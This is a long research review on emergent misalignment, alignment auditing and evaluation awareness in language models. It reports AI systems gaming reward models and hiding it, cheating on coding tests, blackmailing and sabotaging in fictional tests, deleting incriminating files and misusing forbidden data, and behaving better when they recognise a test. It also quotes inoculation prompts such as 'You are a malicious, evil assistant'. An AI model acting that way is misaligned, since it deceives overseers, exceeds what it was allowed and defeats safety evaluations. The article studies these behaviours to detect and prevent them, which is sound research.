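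### A hundred good examples

Ordinary training was hard to beat as a repair. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which represented a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, a few kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal levels.

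Steering has given less complete repairs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice gave Llama-3.3-70B a misalignment rate of 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The model's honesty scores ended up above the original model's, which shows that a vector can restore one trait without undoing all the damage. Both the model and the steering direction differ from OpenAI's.

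Prompts that resemble the training data can bring out misalignment, so the 0.1% figure may be too low. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, several times the rate without it but still very low. On these prompts, retraining afterwards therefore worked much better than mixing good and bad data from the start.

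### Adding the trait during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to prevent bad traits rather than repair them. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An operator can subtract the vector while the model runs, but Chen and Arditi instead recommend preventative steering, which means adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

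Researchers can prevent a model from learning a bad trait by adding that trait during training, as a simplified example shows. Suppose fitting the training examples requires 3 units of sycophancy along the vector v, and the model starts with none. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply all 3. If the researchers add 3v to the residual stream during training, the weights don't have to supply any. When the researchers stop adding 3v after training, the sycophancy disappears.

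Real models behave less neatly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that displayed either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100% afterwards. The table gives the rates after training with the strongest steering. It also shows how often the models trained on hallucination complied with harmful requests, without and with steering:

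| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

General ability and coherence hardly changed. But the hallucination vector unintentionally changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, because the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals and steering may have prevented some of that damage. With the sycophancy vector, harmful compliance in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5-14B, results improved on one safety test, but on another, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the large ones in the table.

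Preventative steering has done better against emergent misalignment, perhaps because the broad trait there is a by-product of the training data rather than something every example displays. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that steering cut emergent misalignment by about 95% on average, and computing the steering vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Mixing safe examples into the training data also achieved about 95%. But the paper recommends carefully selected safety data over the vector, because models trained with that data could still learn harmless new tasks.

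### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning to use an unwanted cue, whereas SHIFT removes the cue from a finished classifier. Researchers first find directions that represent the unwanted concept, then remove them from the residual stream during fine-tuning. Anything that earlier layers write along those directions then has no effect on the answer, so strengthening it would not reduce the training loss. The model has to fit the examples in some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions.

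The other way of fitting the examples may be just as bad. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method, which penalises a model during training for using features linked to misalignment. Misalignment came back with longer training. Blocking a larger set of features reduced it again, which suggests that the model had switched to other directions in the same layer. Understanding how some features produce a behaviour is therefore not enough to prevent it if the model can learn to produce it with others.

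*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering and CAFT with behavioural methods in nine experiments. Each training set displayed one trait the researchers wanted the model to learn and one they didn't. In one set, the answers were in French, which was the wanted trait, but recommended dangerous extreme sports, which can cause emergent misalignment. Including both traits makes the test fair, because a method can't do well just by preventing the model from learning. On average, preventative steering and a method that used no internal access were the best of the existing methods at keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the other, while CAFT did worse.

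### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

That method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out afterwards. The idea is the same as in preventative steering, but it uses a sentence instead of a vector. The instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (training by reward).

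However, the trait often remains, and a prompt can bring it back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily restored the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found that innocent prompts can do this too. They used training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question included a certain formatting instruction. When they inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models did this in 1% of answers or fewer with no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", led the models to identify as Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

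A model's activations help predict which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before it answers with its activations under the inoculation prompt. The more similar they were, the more of the behaviour came back, and this similarity predicted its return better than the text of the prompts alone. A developer could use it to decide which prompts to test first. This requires access to the activations but not an understanding of the circuit.

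Inoculation also fails when a prompt can't produce the trait. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher it didn't know, hoping it would learn to write French but not the cipher. Asking for the cipher in the prompt didn't stop the model from learning it. In three experiments of this kind, prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two, so a steering vector can be useful when prompting fails. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) adds that the prompt has to name the trait accurately, which may be impossible if nobody knows what the trait is.

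But the best method in these three experiments used two LoRAs rather than a prompt or a persona vector. Riché and colleagues trained one LoRA to show only the bad trait, attached it to the model with its weights frozen, trained a second LoRA on the mixed data, and then removed the first. This worked in all three experiments, and the simplest version added none of the hidden triggers that inoculation prompting leaves behind. The method also gave the best trade-offs over all nine experiments, although the margins of error were wide. It doesn't require knowing where in the network the trait is, but it does require examples of the trait, so it would not help with one that developers haven't noticed.

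### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has described a behavioural remedy on a much larger scale. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave them a motive and an opportunity. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like the tests, with responses in which the model never misbehaved. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

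They matched that result with a dataset about 1/28 the size, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broad automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), and without that step the rate was 19%.

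Another approach, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training covered too few situations in which the model acts on its own using software tools, and that in those situations it defaulted to acting like the AI characters it had learned from fiction. Their explanation resembles OpenAI's persona explanation, but they reached it by changing the training data and the test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. They did not look for a persona feature, and they acknowledge that they lack a complete mechanistic explanation for several of their findings.

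Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test may not fix its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

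## Finding a hidden objective

Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can hide a problem from that test, so someone checking a new model has to look for flaws without knowing what they are. This is called an alignment audit. To compare internal and behavioural auditing methods, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Auditors who haven't been told what the flaw is then try to find it using each kind of method.

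### A model that exploits its grader

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The objective concerned the reward model, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Marks's group held back the other five as a test, and the model acted on those too, so it had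 learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

The winning teams used unusual prompts to bring out odd behaviour, found features related to reward models with sparse autoencoders, and searched the training data, where they found the invented research. Marks's group introduced a behavioural method called user sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

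The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't establish that internal access made the difference. A team with the data but no weights might have won too. With four teams and one model, differences in skill or luck could also have mattered.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Their agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the successful autoencoder may have worked largely as a complicated way to search the training data.

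### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of at most 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description and produces a vector ĥ. It never sees h.
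3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ smaller. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction.

The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.12, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

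This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be attending to in a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

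An NLA gives convenient access to what an activation contains, but it doesn't trace a circuit.

### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente's group tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 game. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the group chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and establish that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

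Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. The NLA described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

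This is good evidence that internal access can help, because the agents without NLAs could question the same model. The success rate is still low. If each run had an independent 12% chance, twenty runs would have about a 92% chance of finding the answer at least once, but a real auditor would then have to recognise the right report among the twenty. The scoring may also have slightly favoured NLAs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule to an earlier grading scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They did check the new scheme against their own judgement of 22 reports.

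Training data remained the best clue. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented paper, often found it almost at once, and an NLA didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there, but an NLA did help them.

The NLA's verbalizer may have recalled the invented paper instead of reading it from the activation, because it started as a copy of the flawed model and so had the paper in its own weights. One result suggests that the activation mattered. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general, which fits earlier work that found features for reward-model bias only near the middle of the network. The source may not matter much to an auditor as long as the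 clue is right, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use the description as an account of what the model was computing at that moment.

### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions also include made-up details. Given a passage about Korean royal records, one NLA named a source the passage never mentioned. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that descriptions were right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotations or numbers only 24%.

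An auditor can catch mistakes like these by reading the original text. A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe has far less capacity to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims were more often true, but they could check this only for claims about the text.

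Intervening on the model gives a stronger check. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector, and the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

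That vector might just have promoted the word "mouse". In another test, a user asked Opus for an odd number while a standing instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd answers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to give, so the description had probably captured part of why Opus chose even numbers. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

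### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single flawed model is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only praise to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either with examples of replies that kept the secret or with a harsher method that also penalised replies that revealed it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

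The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each test it had at most one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings for the target to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
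| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to continue replies that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The agent writes the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The best internal tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering vector derived from prompts that draw out confessions. Each tool did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit.

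The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, they made almost no difference. On models given the harsher training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. When the harsher training was combined with training on conversations, no tool, including the output tools, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

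AuditBench is fairer than the 2025 game because every agent had the same basic access, but it still doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model. The most successful output tools had a second model to write varied prompts, and without it they were no better than chat. The sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles all read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and might have done better on prompts as varied as those the output tools used.

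### Evidence that an agent does not use

Several tools that inspect the model's internals found relevant evidence but didn't help the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In one kind of failure, the agent has relevant evidence but doesn't connect it to the right hypothesis, which is harder than confirming one it already suspects. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the answers to the tests into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating.

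Misleading evidence does more harm. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. Agents can also neglect a good tool. They never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

When the agent did follow the evidence, an internal tool could help a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because features about regulation prompted the agent to ask about policy. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 when it used prefilling with a helper.

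A better auditor may close part of the gap, in behavioural audits too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (October 2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models through conversation alone. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure, and its skill carried over to AuditBench's models. The most successful version learned to run controlled experiments, changing one detail of a scenario at a time, instead of pressing the model to confess.

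In their earlier attempts, an auditor rewarded for alarming findings learned to make them up, and the researchers had to include models with no planted flaw to keep false alarms rare. Every target in AuditBench has a secret, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the scores don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model.

### Auditing by neuron

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models included some with backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a trigger), some with emergent misalignment, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and they also built methods that search the weights for them.

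An auditor who works from the weights can look for a backdoor without having to guess its trigger. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model can suggest what fine-tuning changed.

But this kind of audit needs a clean original model for comparison. It also tests whether neurons reveal flaws added by a short, specialised round of training, and such flaws may be unusually easy to see.

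### How the flaw got there

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects how easy it is to find. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small models of about a billion parameters each. The quirks were believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. With some extra versions, they had 61 models in total.

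For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the different versions showed it about equally often. If a tool then found the quirk more easily in one version than in another, the quirk's strength would not be the reason. They also checked that the versions almost never showed the quirk when the subject didn't call for it.

Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model. The seventh, the integrated method, is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. It repeats a stage of the model's original training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but alters some pairs to favour the quirk. The researchers also made another 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of one that already has the quirk.

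An activation oracle read each model's activations on unrelated prompts, and a language model that didn't know the quirk tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table gives the average success rates:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
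| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a finished model further trained on pairs of answers | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated model | 4.8% |

These figures come from models that, for any one quirk, behave much alike. An interpretability tool could look excellent or nearly useless depending on which model its developers tested it on. The other tools in the study also gave very different results across versions, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk and the model. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, so the variation was not just noise.

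Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the standard methods leave traces because their training texts are written in an unnatural style. A distilled model learns from ordinary-looking answers and doesn't pick up that style. Mixing in unrelated training data, another proposed way to make the models more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

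The study also shows an advantage for internal methods when nobody knows what to ask. A language model that read the ordinary answers to unrelated prompts almost never worked out the quirk, while the oracle often did for the standard models. But a tester who happened to ask for a dinner recipe would soon have noticed the Italian food.

The oracle also had help that real auditors may not get, because it read how the model's activations differed from those of the version from before it had the quirk. The tools generally did worse without this comparison, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference version.

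More realistic models may not always be harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The higher-scoring models had also changed less from the original model in other respects. With 19 models the correlation is uncertain, but it suggests that some training methods make a quirk harder to read by damaging the model. That damage would make finding the quirk harder without making the test more realistic.

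### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws are useful for testing a tool because the researchers already know what the flaw is, and a tool that misses even an easy one is unlikely to be dependable. Success is harder to interpret, because the distilled models show that a tool can work on one version of a flaw and fail on another that behaves the same way. Nobody knows which version a naturally arising flaw would resemble. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learned, but they didn't test this. Their models were also very small and had harmless quirks, so the results may not carry over to deception in a large model.

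The few cases from real models are therefore valuable. Lindsey writes that there is a growing need to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations have no known answer to check against, so investigators have to confirm an explanation in some other way.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but it still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found that the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In four other conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions also named the language well before the model used it.

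This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples in the data. They got the idea from the NLA, but their evidence came from changing a prompt and searching the training data.

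In another case, a tool gave Opus the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. This time the researchers confirmed it by tracing part of the circuit. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the question, and they influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

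## Testing a model that recognises tests

Auditors see only how a model behaves during the audit. If the model recognises the audit as a test and behaves better for that reason, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" or "test awareness".

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The tests then show a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. In similar situations outside testing, if the model never mistakes them for tests, the rate would be 5%.

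Testers could discard every transcript in which the model mentions a test, but that works only if the model says so whenever it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Being asked may have helped Opus 4.6 notice some of the tests, but a tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

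### The search inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran into this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. One of its test sets had 100 invented scenarios that each gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, gives a misbehaviour rate of zero. But in over 80% of the scenarios, the model said that it seemed to be in a test. By the 3/n rule, 100 clean results put the misbehaviour rate below 3%. Counting only the roughly 20 scenarios where the model made no such remark raises that bound to about 15%.

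To see what had changed during training, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features whose activity rose most on the misbehaviour tests were related to fakery. The researchers picked out four and labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the 100 scenarios, they measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the features couldn't simply be reflecting the model's own remarks about a test.

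A second method used only the models' logits. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model from an older one:

amplified logit = new logit + α(new logit − old logit)

With α = 1, a token whose logit is 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a logit of 3. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way, the model called out tests more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. In one example it called out a test when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that some recognition was already present but too weak to appear in the text.

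The researchers then assembled 14 directions to suppress. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four above and others such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

### What suppression changed

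| Test | Mentioned a test, before | Misbehaved, before | Misbehaved, highest rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing most of them either left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved.

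In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been passing a company's proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window gives the assistant a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. The model normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so, and that this contributed to its refusal.

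Anthropic also tried suppression in longer audits, in which another model builds up a scenario over many turns. At least two directions increased several kinds of misbehaviour when suppressed: the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the difference between the fictional and real prompts. Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing goals of its own.

Nanda credits simple subtraction for this result, but an autoencoder feature also worked and was one of the two most effective directions in the audits. The contrast between simple and elaborate tools is therefore less sharp than Nanda suggests.

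### Awareness, other content or damage

Anthropic wanted to know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppressing that recognition shows this only if it changes nothing else. It may do so, since the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and random features had weaker effects. However, every direction reduced the model's remarks about tests, while only some increased misbehaviour, and a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them. In the longer audits, misbehaviour tended to rise as talk of testing fell, but the trend was noisy.

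The directions may also represent things other than test recognition. A feature for suspicious material presumably helps a model detect fraud as well as artificial scenarios. Suppressing it could make the model more likely to follow a dishonest instruction, and the steered model would then misbehave more than the unmodified model does in use. This explanation fits well with the misbehaviour Anthropic saw, which was compliance with harmful requests.

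In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's report on that model, which found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 spots misuse, and that the model would do the same in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that features for sycophancy raised its test awareness about as much as features for scheming did. Directions with quite different labels can therefore affect test awareness.

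Steering might also have damaged the model. The random-feature control is good evidence against this for the autoencoder directions, and Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts. But the researchers didn't scale the prompt-pair directions to the same size, so the control doesn't cover those. They also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without obvious degradation. When the model deleted the incriminating files, it wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning.

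In another transcript, the behaviour looks less like a result of damage. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a content filter on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that doing so violated the data policy, so it understood the rule it was breaking.

Damage therefore seems unlikely to account for all the results, but nobody has separated lost awareness from lost suspicion. Anthropic's check on unsteered behaviour does little to resolve this. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted only slightly better than chance which ones were misaligned. Steering these features can change behaviour, but their activity explains little of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

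### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had taken the scenarios for real, so we can't check whether suppression reproduced that behaviour. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently under evaluation and in deployment. As Donnelly and colleagues describe the work, the model wrote type hints (notes in Python code on what kind of data a variable holds) under evaluation but not in deployment. It also treated any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment made it write fewer type hints.

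The researchers knew in advance that a deployed version should leave out type hints, so they could tell that steering had moved the behaviour in the right direction. This is good evidence that the method can work. But using type hints has nothing to do with ethics, so the experiment can't show whether suppressing a model's awareness of being tested also makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

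Donnelly's group built a model that reveals what it recognises on each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on some 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training taught the model to keep § in its answers but to stop writing about tests in its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol, first with a prompt that only identifies the model as a member of the family, and then after three attempts to change what it recognises:

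| Dataset | No attempt | Told "not an evaluation" | Told it is deployed | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues steered the model with a vector from Hua's group, the most effective one they found that did not harm the model's performance. Steering nearly eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but the symbol still appeared on nine out of ten exam questions. A steering vector may therefore fail on the tests that are easiest to recognise.

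A sentence in the prompt did much better, but it may not have changed what the model recognised. Since the model had learned to write § only under evaluation, "not an evaluation" could work as an instruction to leave the symbol out. Telling the model that it was deployed had little effect on exam questions, and Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The sentence may also fail with a real model that recognises it as a possible trick.

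They then used the symbol to test whether activations reveal recognition that the model doesn't put into words. They tried linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words the model is likely to produce later. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen answer with the symbol above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The median scores across four datasets were 0.66 for the best probe, 0.63 for the best oracle and 0.72 for the best version of the lens. On one of the four, a set of prompts designed to trigger test awareness, none of these did clearly better than chance.

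This should have been an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. But the symbol appeared mostly on prompts formatted like exams. It appeared on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the original Qwen model had sometimes remarked that the user might be testing it. The study therefore gives better evidence about detecting when a model recognises a quiz than about detecting the suspicion that matters in a safety test.

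### Reading awareness from activations

Anthropic had reported more encouraging measurements six months earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, on Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure. On seven of those, the model never mentioned a test.

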